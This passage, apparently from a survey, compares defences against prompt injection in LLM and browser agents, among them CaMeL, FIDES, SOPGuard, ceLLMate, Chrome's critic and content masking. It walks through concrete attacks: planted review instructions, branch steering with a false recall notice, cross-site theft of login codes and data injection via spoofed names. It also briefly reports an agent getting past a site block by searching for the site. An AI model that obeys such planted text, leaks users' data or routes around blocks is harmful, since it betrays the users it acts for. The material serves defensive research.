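*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites a task completion rate of 77% for CaMeL on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded, and CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens. Task completion can fall much further for some kinds of work. Garby and colleagues report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves its completion rate on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Someone also has to write and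 maintain the policies. Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, doubts that ordinary users can do this, and worries that people who face constant approval requests will approve everything.

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. One is the flaw in the example of the two shopping sessions, where a skipped step leaves a label unchanged and can reveal a secret. Another is that CaMeL can retry a failed program, but the retry loop is outside the part that tracks labels. Each retry can leak a little information, so many retries can leak a whole secret. Garby and colleagues built their own agent in LLMbda. With checks always on, it completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without checks, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs.

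AgentDojo's attacks are also fixed, and Narisetty and colleagues warn that FIDES and CaMeL haven't had a standard, independent test against attackers who adapt to them. They ran a small test of this kind on a related system, Progent, which limits the tools and arguments an agent may use. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with Progent in mind did no better, at 2.6%. One small model and one handwritten attack are weak evidence, but there is still reason to expect these defences to hold up better than filters, because an attacker who completely fools the model still has to find an action that the policy allows.

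### Counting approvals

Task completion rates may understate the value of labels. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, point out that commercial agents already ask for approval before many consequential actions. Earlier studies compared an agent that used labels and never asked for approval with an undefended agent that could act as though the user had approved everything.

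To make the comparison fair, they count approvals. Let $v(\tau_i)$ be the number of calls in the agent's run $\tau_i$ on task $i$ that fail the policy check and so need approval. With $n$ tasks, the completion rate with at most $k$ approvals per task is

$$\text{TCR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{\,i : \tau_i \text{ completes task } i \text{ and } v(\tau_i) \le k\,\}\bigr|.$$

They also add up the approvals over all completed tasks.

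Besides improving security, labels let agents using o3-mini complete more AgentDojo tasks without asking the user for approval. A basic agent that asked before every consequential action needed 48.2 approvals in total, averaged over five runs, and completed 24.3% of tasks without any. Adding labels, so that it asked only when a call failed the policy check, reduced the total to 32.4 and raised the share of tasks completed without approval to 35.5%. FIDES needed 18.8 approvals and completed 50.1% of tasks without any.

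Kolluri and colleagues then built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that gives the planner the policies and the planner's own context label. The planner must give a reason before opening a variable, and can ask the user to endorse the contents. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, opening it without endorsement may mean the user has to approve ten actions, while endorsing it takes one approval. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks with no approvals. With o4-mini, it needed 19.2 approvals in total, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks overall (73.2% against 75.7%).

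However, a user who endorses the email accepts everything in it, so a harmful eleventh job would get through along with the other ten. Kolluri and colleagues didn't test whether people would notice. They counted the requests without asking any real users, and assumed that users would approve harmless calls and stop harmful ones. They also note that approvals, unlike labels, catch ordinary model mistakes, so fewer approvals may mean fewer chances to catch them.

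### A click has no fixed meaning

All of these policies rely on knowing what a tool does. The designer of `send_email(to, subject, body)` knows in advance that it sends data out and that `to` determines who gets it, so the harness can require a Trusted recipient whatever the message contains.

A browser agent instead proposes `click(42)`, which places an order on the shop page but might open more reviews on the next one. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) note in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* that many of the relevant buttons appear only after the agent has acted, so a planner can't list them in advance. The text on a button doesn't reliably show what the button does, since a seller can label any link "Continue". Asking the model what a click will do is also unreliable, because the model may have read T.'s review, which could influence its answer.

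The harness could treat every click as consequential. Kolluri and colleagues did so when they tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark of attacks on browser agents using simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. They hid all user-written content in variables and required a Trusted context for clicking, typing and going to an address. Attacks diverted a basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the site and the OpenAI model (GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini or o4-mini). No attack diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent in every comparison.

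But the WASP tasks only ask the agent to comment on a post or upvote it, so it never has to read what users wrote. The kettle task requires reading reviews, and once the agent opens one, its context becomes Untrusted. Every later click then needs approval, including the one that shows the next page of reviews. If the harness treats clicks as harmless instead, T. can get the agent to place an order.

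Data is also harder to label on a web page. An email tool returns the sender, date and body in separate fields, so a programmer can decide once how to label each, but page elements come without a record of who wrote them. To use FIDES or CaMeL on a page, a designer therefore needs a way to label its elements and determine what each click does.

### Planning a whole computer task in advance

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that work from screenshots. The planner writes the entire plan before any model reads the screen, with branches for the situations it predicts. At each step, a quarantined vision model describes the screen. Another quarantined model checks the description against a condition in the plan, such as whether a cookie notice is visible, and the harness takes the matching branch. The vision model also finds the coordinates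 of the buttons the plan needs.

Such plans have to be long. They averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five and four for AgentDojo plans. In a typical run, roughly half of the plan went unused because it covered situations that didn't arise.

Foerster and colleagues tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs, using 109 tasks that an undefended agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed. The planned version, with the same model reading the screen, completed 28.4% of them on its first attempt and 56.9% in at least one of five attempts. The higher figure is an upper limit, because a user would need some way to recognise the successful attempt. A CaMeL-style planner used about 1.9 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. A FIDES-style planner, which runs again at every step with the whole history, used about 30 times as many.

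Planning in advance prevents a page from adding steps, but the page can still affect which of the planned steps the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In the kettle task, a careful planner might include a branch for buying the replacement if the maker has recalled the first kettle. T.'s false recall notice then makes the agent take that branch. An advertisement that looks like an ordinary part of the page can also mislead the vision model about where to click. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screenshot with the DOM and asking an independent model for a second opinion, but attacks got past both checks. Making the checks more sensitive interfered with legitimate tasks.

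Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues tested branch steering on 101 tasks in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (October 2026). The attack worked in 94.4% of cases against an ordinary agent using UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model, and in 89.5% against a dual-model version in which GPT-5 did the planning. Planning ahead therefore gave very little protection.

The paper's own system, COBRA, also sets limits for each branch in advance, such as which sites it may contact and what values it may send. With the same two models, COBRA blocked every attack and kept 97% of the dual-model version's performance on harmless tasks. But an attack counted as successful only if it broke the limits in force at that point. If the limits allowed any kettle under $40, persuading the agent to buy a worse one wouldn't count.

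### Typed interfaces for websites

Piet and colleagues would replace clicks with a typed site interface, which is a set of named functions for one website, such as `search_products` or `add_to_basket`, with documented inputs, outputs and effects. The planner writes a program using these functions before it sees any content from the site. To buy the kettle, the program would search for kettles under $40, fetch their reviews, have a quarantined model score them, and order the kettle with the best score.

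As with a Clark-Wilson checkout procedure, T. can't add gift cards or raise the budget but can still influence which kettle the agent buys. Here, T. does so by misleading the quarantined model. Piet and colleagues accept this as a remaining weakness and exclude false reviews that would also fool a person.

The protection comes from fixing the program before the agent reads any reviews, not from the typed interface. With the same interface, an agent that chose its actions one at a time could call `get_reviews`, read T.'s instruction, and then call `add_to_basket`. Both functions would work correctly, and the user would still have an unwanted item in the basket.

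To estimate how many web tasks would suit this approach, six annotators reviewed the 860 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark built on copies of shopping sites, forums and other websites. They judged that 81% needed only ordinary code and the other 19% also needed a quarantined model to interpret text. They found no task in which the agent had to take its next steps from something it read. However, the annotators assumed that every site had a complete interface, and they didn't run any agents. The existing interface of WebArena's forum covers only 33% of the forum's tasks.

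Chow, Zhu and colleagues built the system, which they called Baya, in November 2026 (*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, 2026). They wrote the missing functions by hand for four WebArena sites. Listing what each site offers wasn't enough, because the documentation often left out essential rules. In the shop's interface, for example, size and colour were optional when adding an item to the basket, but clothing orders failed without them. When a program fails, Baya can rewrite it up to three times. The planner sees only error messages that contain no website content, so an attacker can't reach the planner through them.

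| Agent | Tasks completed | Attack success rate on WASP | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baya | 77.8% | 0% | 327 seconds |
| Step-by-step agent with the same interface | 66.7% | 16.2% | 87 seconds |
| Step-by-step agent with a browser only | 55.1% | 25.5% | 60 seconds |

The completion rates cover 581 tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. For the attacks, Chow and colleagues used DeepSeek V4 Flash in place of Luna. Unlike FIDES and CaMeL on AgentDojo, Baya completed more tasks than the undefended agents. Part of its lead over the browser-only agent comes from the handmade functions, but it also completed more tasks than the agent that had the same functions. It was nearly four times slower than that agent. The attack tests covered only hijacking, not attempts to influence which product the agent picks.

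Building these interfaces by hand for the whole web would take an enormous amount of work, and they would need updating as websites change. A model could explore a site and write the functions itself, but it would then be reading text written by strangers. Piet and colleagues warn that an attacker could use this to plant a hidden action in a function such as `get_reviews`, which every later program would treat as trusted. They suggest working from the site's own source code or from test accounts, and having people check the results, but they regard doing this at scale as an open problem, and agents still have to click through sites that don't have these interfaces.

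## Limits set by web origin or by network request

On sites without typed interfaces, a harness can still use the origin of every page and the requests sent to servers, since the browser already handles both. SOPGuard asks the user before an agent writes data from one origin into a page from another. ceLLMate checks the requests that an agent's clicks produce. Google's protections for Chrome limit which origins the agent may use and have a second model check its actions. The browser doesn't record who wrote a given review, but none of the three needs that information because they don't label individual page elements by trust.

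### Agents that carry data between sites

The same-origin policy restricts scripts, but an agent can read one site and type what it read into another, as Comet did with the Gmail login code. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven products in January and February 2026. Atlas in agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet all read iframes from other origins. An iframe is a page displayed inside another page, as many advertisements are. On Atlas, they demonstrated a theft in which the agent copied text from another site's iframe into a form that sent it to the attacker. The assistants in Brave, Edge and Firefox didn't read any iframes, even those from the same site.

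*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) measures how often agents carry private data across origins. Its benchmark, SOPBench, pairs ten kinds of private page, such as bank accounts and airline bookings, with five kinds of page where a leak would matter (X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms). GPT-5.4 generated most of the pages. In a typical run, the user asks the agent to complete a task on the private page and then reply to a post on the second page. An attacker has planted instructions near that post to include a private detail from the first page. A run counts as a violation only if the exact data the attacker wanted ends up on the second site.

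All five browser agents in the test often leaked data. Wang and colleagues ran the two commercial products, Atlas and Comet, by hand, three times for each of the 50 pairings. Atlas with GPT-5.5 leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs. Comet leaked it in 92 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 100 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because the other three agents, VisualWebArena, SeeAct and BrowserOS, are open source, Wang and colleagues could also test them against an automated search for better attack text. On Reddit pages, BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 leaked data in an average of 20% of runs with handwritten attacks and 54% with attacks found by the search. On Google Forms, where the attacker owns the whole page, even the handwritten attacks worked 98% of the time.

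These rates are far higher than the 2.64% per attempt that Anthropic reported for Fable 5.1 in its browser test. The models in SOPBench are older, but the attack also requires a smaller change in the agent's behavior. The user has already told the agent to write something on the page, so the planted text only has to change what it writes.

SOPBench also includes passive violations, which need no attacker. The user asks the agent to summarise a page that contains an iframe from a private site, and to put the summary in a text box on that page. BrowserOS copied the private content into the box every time, with all three models tested. The agent did roughly what the user asked, so this result is less alarming than it looks. Wang and colleagues saw no leaks when the agent visited the two sites one after the other and neither contained planted text.

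### SOPGuard: labelling data with its origin

SOPGuard, which Wang and colleagues released in June 2026 and built into BrowserOS, keeps a database of what the agent has read. Each entry contains a piece of text and the origin it came from. The harness adds an entry whenever the agent reads a page. After each response, it asks the agent's own model to pick out any new data in that response, such as a summary or an average, and to say which earlier entries the data came from. If $J$ is that set of entries and $O_j$ is the set of origins attached to entry $j$, the new data gets the origins

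$$O = \bigcup_{j \in J} O_j .$$

Before the agent types text into a page, the harness compares the text's origins with the page's. If any differ, it sends the user an approval request naming the two sites. A user who wants the agent to copy an address from a shop into a Discord message can approve the request.

An origin label used like this is a confidentiality label, so it doesn't limit which text may influence the agent.

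SOPGuard also does not assume that everything in the context influenced the next action. Under that assumption, anything the agent writes would carry the origin of every site it has visited, and the harness would have to ask about almost all typing after the first change of site. Wang and colleagues rejected this because it would cause too many false alarms. SOPGuard instead lets the model choose $J$, which avoids most of the false alarms but makes the check depend on a model that may have read an attacker's text.

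Wang and colleagues tested how well models choose origins by comparing each model's set with one that people had worked out. The score is the number of origins in both sets divided by the number in either. If the right answer is the shop alone and the model names the shop and Gmail, the score is 0.5. With data from two to ten origins, GPT-5.4 and o3 averaged at least 0.955. GPT-5.4-mini did worse, and they warn that the method may not suit weaker models.

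SOPGuard reduced the violation rate on SOPBench to 0.00 for both passive and attacker-driven violations. Task scores on four benchmarks showed no statistically significant change, and tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer. The extra model calls cost money, but Wang and colleagues don't report how much.

The 0.00 excludes writes that the user approved, even if the user was wrong to approve them. It also excludes paraphrases, so leaking "a flight to Lisbon next week" instead of the exact booking would not have counted as a violation with or without SOPGuard.

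An attacker who knows about SOPGuard can try to fool both the agent and the labelling by planting text that claims the public page is the only source of what the agent is about to write. On 100 sampled cases, handwritten attacks like this hardly raised the violation rate. An automated search raised it slightly but needed many more attempts. These results are encouraging, but they come from one team testing its own defence, and Wang and colleagues say stronger attacks may exist.

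They also tried five detectors that look for planted text on the second page, and none did well. BrowseSafe's detector missed between 41% and 64% of the attack pages, depending on the site. WebSentinel missed almost none, but it flagged up to 44% of clean pages. Detectors of this kind can't catch passive violations, which involve no planted text.

### ceLLMate: checking the request behind a click

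SOPGuard checks text that the agent types, but an agent can also do a lot of damage just by clicking. Clicks have no fixed meaning that a rule could refer to. Rules about where the agent may go are easy to get around. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that was blocked from opening the site Hacker News directly and instead searched for it on DuckDuckGo and clicked on the result.

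The ceLLMate system applies its limits to the HTTP requests that the browser sends to a site's server. To place an order, the browser has to send the shop a particular request, and the server acts on that request regardless of how the page labels the order button. The harness therefore doesn't need to interpret the button or know how the agent reached it.

It does need to know what each request means. Meng and colleagues propose that websites publish an agent sitemap, which lists the site's requests with a name and description for each. Policies then refer to the names. For the kettle shop, a version of their Amazon example might look like this:

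| Request | Name in the sitemap | Policy for the kettle task |
|---|---|---|
| GET `/cart/view` | ViewCart | Allow |
| POST `/cart` | UpdateCart | Allow |
| POST `/checkout/place-order` | PlaceOrder | Allow once, if the total is at most $40 |

Without the word "once", a hijacked agent could place many orders for $39. The total may appear on the page but not in the request, so the sitemap can also specify where on the page the harness can find it. But an agent could raise the quantity and place the order before the page updates the total, so ceLLMate makes each action wait until the effects of the previous one have finished.

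A model uses the user's request to select the policies before the agent reads any page. It first predicts which sites the task needs, then chooses the smallest sufficient set of policies from each site's list and fills in values such as the $40 limit. The permissions are fixed once the user confirms them, so T.'s review can't influence them. The user has to name the site, however, and ceLLMate grants nothing for a request like "purchase a coffee maker".

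Meng and colleagues tested this step on 209 shopping, travel and software-hosting tasks with GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model chose exactly the right policies in more than 94% of tasks in every category. On the 32 shopping tasks that also needed values filled in, the models got everything right 81% to 97% of the time. Some errors granted too much access and others too little. One model, for example, confused a wishlist with a shopping basket. Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, and the user has a chance to correct them.

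Meng and colleagues tested enforcement on the GitLab half of WASP. They found WASP's own attacks too weak to be informative, with success rates below 17% even without a defence. So they wrote 12 scripts, one for each attacker goal on GitLab, that carried out the attacker's steps directly, as a completely hijacked agent would. The user's tasks were to comment on an issue or upvote it, and ceLLMate blocked all 12 attacks. This is a good way to test a design that assumes the model can be completely hijacked. But every goal, such as deleting a project or adding an attacker's login key, required a request that the task didn't need. Meng and colleagues left out WASP's Reddit attacks, which mostly have the agent post harmful comments, because posting a comment is a legitimate action there. They also didn't measure how many tasks agents could finish under ceLLMate.

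The checks increased the loading time of a series of GitLab pages by between 7.25% and 15%, depending on whether the sitemap had 100, 200 or 300 entries. The largest increase was about two seconds over 11 page loads. The delay would be a smaller share of the time a real task takes, since an agent spends most of its time waiting for the model.

Writing the sitemaps is the bigger burden. Meng and colleagues wrote 51 entries for GitLab by hand and expect websites to write the rest, as they already do for other security settings. A sitemap takes less work than a full typed interface because the agent still uses the ordinary pages, but every site needs one. A request missing from the sitemap gets no more protection than it has today. ceLLMate also doesn't check WebSockets, a separate kind of connection that many sites use for live updates.

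### Chrome's origin sets and action critic

Google's design needs nothing from websites. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, December 2025) describes the protections around Gemini, the model that acts as Chrome's agent.

For each task, Chrome keeps two sets of origins. The agent may read pages from the read-only set, and may read, click and type on pages from the read-writable set. Chrome doesn't show the model iframes from origins in neither set. A gating function that receives no page content selects the origins the task needs, and the agent can't add one without the function's approval. An agent hijacked while buying a kettle therefore shouldn't be able to open Gmail. Chrome also lets the agent open a web address generated by the model only if the address is known and public, because a made-up address can carry private data to an attacker's server.

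The User Alignment Critic is a second Gemini model that checks each action the agent proposes. It receives the user's goal and a description of the action, but no unfiltered page content, and it vetoes actions that don't serve the goal. This partly reverses the quarantined model of earlier designs, because the model that reads the page proposes the actions and the critic, which hasn't read it, can block them.

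Chrome also uses a classifier to check every page the agent sees for planted instructions. The agent needs the user's permission to open banking and medical sites or to sign in with a saved password. It will "try to pause" before purchases, payments and messages.

Parker gives no attack success rates or task completion rates, so outsiders can judge only the design. The first version was simpler than planned and tracked only the read-writable set. That would fit with Roesner and Kohlbrenner's finding, weeks later, that Chrome with Gemini read iframes from other origins. They also note that Google hasn't explained how it decides which origins are relevant, or how well that decision resists malicious input.

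In the second half of 2026, Cyber Security 360's *Con l’architettura agentica di Chrome Enterprise il browser è un'altra cosa* judged the design against advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which wants fixed rules that limit what an agent can do. The article counted the origin sets as such a rule and the critic as a model that can make mistakes. It was right about the critic but a little generous about the origin sets. Chrome enforces the sets with ordinary code, but Parker says a variant of the critic decides whether a new origin may join. An attacker might pass that check by getting the agent to propose a plausible-looking site.

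### What browser makers ship in late 2026

Chrome's agent, which Google calls auto browse, reached some users with Chrome 144, according to Google's *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes*. *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that the agent had reached paying subscribers in India by October 2026. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) lists the agent's protections as of August: the critic, a limit to origins relevant to the task, and a pause for human approval before high-stakes steps such as payments. Companies can also apply their rules against data leaks to the agent. *Future Mode Part 2* doesn't mention separate read-only and read-writable sets, so it is unclear whether Chrome now enforces both.

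Gemini can also browse from Google's own servers, where an Action Safety Agent compares each consequential action with the user's request and the steps taken so far, according to Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*. This gives the agent more information than a description of a single action would, but an attacker may already have influenced the earlier steps. Fixed rules outside the model restrict which addresses Gemini can open, and the user takes over the browser to sign in.

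Google tests auto browse on thousands of simulated websites. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes planting attacks in the sites' text, images and accessibility labels. People looking at a page may never see these labels, but an accessibility snapshot can include them.

OpenAI shut down Atlas on 9 August 2026. In October it moved many of the browser's abilities into its ChatGPT extension for Chrome, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*. With the right permissions, the extension can act on sites where the user is signed in, including Gmail. The Atlas results from early 2026 therefore describe a discontinued product and may not apply to the extension. But an agent is not safer just because it runs as an extension. Roesner and Kohlbrenner gave their strongest warning about Claude for Chrome because, as an extension,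 it could insert scripts into pages.

OpenAI also offers a much blunter limit called Lockdown Mode, which turns off live browsing and agent mode altogether (Constantin, June 2026, *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*). This stops web pages from hijacking the agent, but it also stops the user from using the agent to browse.

### The review and the button share an origin

Suppose the user names the shop and asks for a good kettle under $40. T. could try several things in the review. The table shows how each design's published rules would apply to them, not the results of tests.

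| What T.'s review gets the agent to attempt | SOPGuard | ceLLMate | Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post a login code from Gmail as a reply to the review | Asks the user | Blocks it, as the task doesn't need Gmail | Blocks it if Gmail is outside the origin sets |
| Send T. a $500 gift card from the shop | Allows it | Blocks it, as the total is over $40 | Critic should veto it; otherwise asks the user |
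| Send T. a $35 gift card from the shop | Allows it | Allows it, unless the policy excludes gift cards | Critic should veto it; otherwise asks the user |
| Buy a worse kettle for $38 after a false recall notice | Allows it | Allows it | Critic has little reason to object; asks the user |

All three designs deal well with the first attack, which resembles the one on Comet. The other attacks take place entirely within the shop's site. SOPGuard has no second origin to compare, because the review, the gift card form and the "Place order" button all have the same one. Even T.'s email address counts as the shop's data, since the agent read it on the shop's page.

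ceLLMate limits how much T. can take, and a more detailed policy could limit it further. For example, the sitemap could give gift cards a separate name, and the kettle task wouldn't include it. Meng and colleagues are open about what remains. ceLLMate doesn't track whether untrusted text led to a request, and it can't stop an attacker from misusing one that the policy permits. They also say that ceLLMate blocks branch steering, because it never relies on the page to interpret an action. That is true when the steering leads to a forbidden request. But the false recall notice leads to an ordinary order for less than $40, which the harness has no reason to refuse.

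Chrome's origin sets may help with the sponsored link. If the advertisement sits in an iframe from an advertising company, the full design hides it from the model. But many shops insert advertisements directly into the page, so the browser treats them as the shop's own content. Chrome can't hide the shop's origin, because the agent needs it to buy anything.

The critic is the only part of the three designs that checks whether an action makes sense for the user's task, so it has the best chance of catching the $35 gift card. But buying the worse kettle matches the user's request, and the critic hasn't received the review that prompted the purchase. The user is then the last check, and sees a request to buy a $38 kettle. To find anything wrong, the user would need to know about the false recall notice.

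## Untrusted Content Masking: hiding what the site owner cannot vouch for

A shop knows which text on its pages came from customers, because its own software put that text there. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, July 2026) describes a system that uses this knowledge. The site's owner marks every element whose content the owner can't vouch for, and the harness hides those elements before the agent sees the page. To learn anything about the hidden text, the agent must query a quarantined model, which can return only a number, a date, a yes or no, or a choice from a list.

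This comes close to Biba's strict policy, with the typed answers as the one exception. The agent never reads the review, so its context stays Trusted and it can keep clicking. It still looks at each page before choosing its next action, so it doesn't need CaMeL's complete plan or Baya's typed site interface.

### From a review to a number

The site owner marks an element as untrusted by adding the attribute `data-untrusted="true"` to its HTML, along with a readable name such as "review". Content counts as untrusted if the owner can't vouch for it, whether it is a customer's comment, an advertisement or a listing imported from another company. A script in the page finds the marked elements, hides their content and displays an identifier instead. It also watches the DOM so it can mask marked elements that load later.

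The agent works from screenshots. Written out as a snapshot, the masked shop page would look roughly like this:

```
[11] heading  "Steel kettle, 1.7 litres"
[12] text     "$34.00"
[13] button   "Add to basket"
[21] text     id: review:0
[30] link     id: advertisement:0
[41] text     "Pay with saved card ending 4417"
[42] button   "Place order"
```

The agent can tell that the page has a review and where it is, but can't read it. The card details stay visible because the system has integrity labels but no confidentiality labels.

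Suppose the agent wants to know whether customers like the kettle. It sends the harness a query with four parts:

```
element:   review:0
question:  How satisfied is this reviewer with the kettle?
type:      integer
limits:    from 1 to 5
```

The harness looks up the element and gives its text and the question to the quarantined model, which writes a sentence or two of reasoning and then an answer. The harness discards the reasoning and checks that the answer is a whole number from 1 to 5. If it is, the agent receives only that number. T.'s review also contains an instruction for agents to buy gift cards, and the quarantined model might follow it and answer "buy gift cards". That answer isn't a whole number, so the check fails and the agent never sees it.

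The agent can ask for five types of answer: a Boolean, an integer, a float, a date, or an enum (one option from a list that the agent supplies). Numbers need a minimum and a maximum, an enum can have at most ten options, and the agent can query each element only five times per task. Without such limits, an attacker could spell out a message through many small answers. One choice from ten options carries about 3.3 bits, so five choices carry about 17 bits, or roughly two characters of ordinary text. A number from a wide range can carry more.

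Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) proposed typed answers in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. They argue that a command needs some free text, which a number, a Boolean or a choice from a vetted list can't contain. One of their test systems was a shopping agent using GPT-4o. Its quarantined model scored each review from 0 to 10 for relevance and for how strongly it supported the product, and the agent saw the median of each score. Instructions planted in reviews turned an undefended agent away from 31.7% of the products it would otherwise have chosen. With typed answers, they turned it away from none, and the agent completed about as many of the 500 shopping requests as it had without them (22.4% against 21.8%).

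Jacob and colleagues had the designer fix the questions in advance, whereas Nikolić and colleagues let the agent write its own question and choose the type as it works. The second approach suits an agent that encounters a new page every few seconds.

The two systems share a weakness that FIDES tries to avoid by keeping the Untrusted label on such answers. Untrusted Content Masking drops the label, so once an answer has the right type, the agent can use it to decide anything, including whether to click "Place order". In Biba's terms, the harness endorses every answer that passes the type check.

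### The right type and the wrong answer

An answer can have the right type and still be false. To find out what an attacker could do with false answers, Nikolić and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 play an attacker on GitLab, a site where programmers store and share code. It could choose every answer the quarantined model gave, as long as the type was correct. Most of the attacks it found only interfered with the user's task, for example by convincing the agent that an action had failed, but two were security problems.

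In the first, the user asks the agent to invite Marko to the user's "dotfiles" repository as a guest. Other people can choose repository names, so the harness masks them. The agent goes down the masked list, querying a quarantined model for a Boolean answer to "Is this project name dotfiles?", and acts on the first "true". An attacker has planted a repository called `malicious_repo` at the top of the list. The quarantined model returns "true" for it, so the agent invites Marko to the attacker's repository.

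No instruction reached the agent in this attack, only a single bit. That bit was enough to make the agent carry out the user's request on the wrong repository, however strictly the harness checked its type.

The second attack could do more damage. The user asks the agent to add `stefan01` to a project as a developer, and the agent types "stefan" into the member search. An attacker has registered the name `stefan_i_am_the_right_person`, which appears in the results. If the quarantined model accepts it as the right user, the attacker gets developer access to the user's project.

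Both attacks are hard to carry out because the attacker has to guess the task in advance and then mislead the quarantined model using only the name of a repository or account. As a partial fix, Nikolić and colleagues also suggest asking about all the candidates at once and treating two "true" answers as a sign of tampering. That should work whenever the genuine repository is among the candidates.

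Data injection is easier on the shop page, because T. has a whole review to write in and buying a kettle is a predictable task. Suppose the agent asks whether the review mentions a safety recall. T.'s review does mention one, so "true" is the correct answer, and T. doesn't have to hijack the quarantined model. The recall is false, but nothing in the harness checks that. Comparing candidates wouldn't help either, because there is no second "true" to reveal the attack.

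Masking limits how far T. can shift an average. The harness sends each hidden element to the quarantined model separately, with a fresh context, so an instruction in one review can't change the scores of the others. To turn a good overall rating into a bad one, T. would have to write a large share of the reviews. But this protection depends on the agent asking a question whose answers can be averaged. One believable recall notice may outweigh fifty good ratings, and probably should if it is true.

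Jacob and colleagues say that their method doesn't prevent manipulation through misinformation. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, argue more generally that a single bit can be enough to steer an agent down a path the attacker wants. Later tests by Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, support them, finding that data injection succeeded against masking 43.3% to 63.3% of the time, depending on the model.

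Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge the gap and propose adding policies like those of FIDES and CaMeL on top of the masks. They also describe an "untrusted mode", in which the agent could read a hidden element but would lose the right to take certain actions, such as leaving the page. They built neither the added policies nor this mode, which would be a form of Biba's low-water-mark policy.

### Tasks completed and money spent

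Nikolić and colleagues first tested masking on ten websites they built, including a shop, a bank, a forum and a travel site. Each site had ten tasks. Half the tasks needed only trusted content, such as filtering for products in size S and counting them. The other half needed content the harness had hidden, such as the number of votes on a forum post. The agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and the quarantined model was Sonnet 4.5 throughout.

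Averaged over three runs, the agents completed about as many tasks with masking as without it, in both halves. Masking multiplied the median cost per task by 1.05 to 1.84, at May 2026 prices. Sonnet 4.6 had a larger relative increase than Sonnet 4.5 but was cheaper in absolute terms. About 15% of tasks cost less with masking. Nikolić and colleagues think this is because a masked page has less clutter, so the agent will, for example, use a filter instead of scrolling through a long list.

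These results are much better than those for FIDES or CaMeL on AgentDojo, but the tasks are easier for this kind of defence. Many of the questions have short answers that fit one of the five types. The team also designed the sites, so every element had a correct label.

The second test used a real application. Nikolić and colleagues ran GitLab behind a proxy that added labels they had written by hand, and took 41 task templates from the WebArena benchmark. A template is a task with blanks to fill in, such as a user's name or a project's. Masked agents solved most of the tasks and lost little compared with undefended ones. Four templates were impossible because they needed free text from a hidden element:

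- changing the title of a project's website in its code
- finding the email address, or a similar detail, of the contributor with the most commits (saved changes) to a branch
- finding the first name and surname of a project's top contributor
- listing the names, or similar details, of a project's top three contributors

In such cases, once the agent declares the task unsolvable, the harness lets it ask the quarantined model for a string as a fallback. Before the agent receives the string, the user sees the question, the hidden content and the proposed answer, and can approve, reject or edit the answer. With this fallback, masked agents completed as many tasks as undefended ones.

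The fallback is secure only if users never approve malicious text. That assumption seems reasonable for instructions, since a user who expects a surname would notice a paragraph about access tokens. It is less reasonable for false data. If the quarantined model returns someone else's email address, the address will look normal, and the user may be unable to tell it is wrong without checking the page. Interrupting the user in four templates out of 41 is tolerable, but an agent that reads a lot of prose, for example to compare complaints about kettles, would need approval so often that users might stop checking what they approve.

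### Attacks on the masked agent

The main tests contained no attacks, so Nikolić and colleagues ran a separate test using WASP's GitLab attacks. The original attacks no longer worked on recent models, partly because the user's task didn't require the agent to read the issue (a bug report or request) that contained the attack.

They strengthened the test in several ways. In the new task, the agent has to read an issue and choose between two comments, depending on whether the issue mentions critical data loss. Issue titles that fit their contents replace WASP's "A note from a gentleman thief". Most of the attacks are written as notes from the user, asking the agent to do one other thing first. Sonnet 4.6 also rewrote failed attacks for up to five rounds, using the target's reasoning as feedback. This produced new text for three of the 12 attacker goals.

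| Defence (Claude Sonnet 4 on GitLab, 2026) | Attack success rate | Task completion rate under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% ± 8 | 97% ± 5 |
| WASP's defensive prompt | 8% ± 8 | 100% |
| Masking | 0% | 100% |
| Masking, with one element mislabeled | 6% ± 5 | Not reported |

The 0% is expected from the design, because the attack text never reaches the agent, so the test mainly confirms that the software hides what it should. It covers only the 12 goals, all instruction injections. An attacker could instead try to make the quarantined model misreport whether the issue mentions data loss, so that the agent posts the wrong comment, but the test wouldn't count that as a success.

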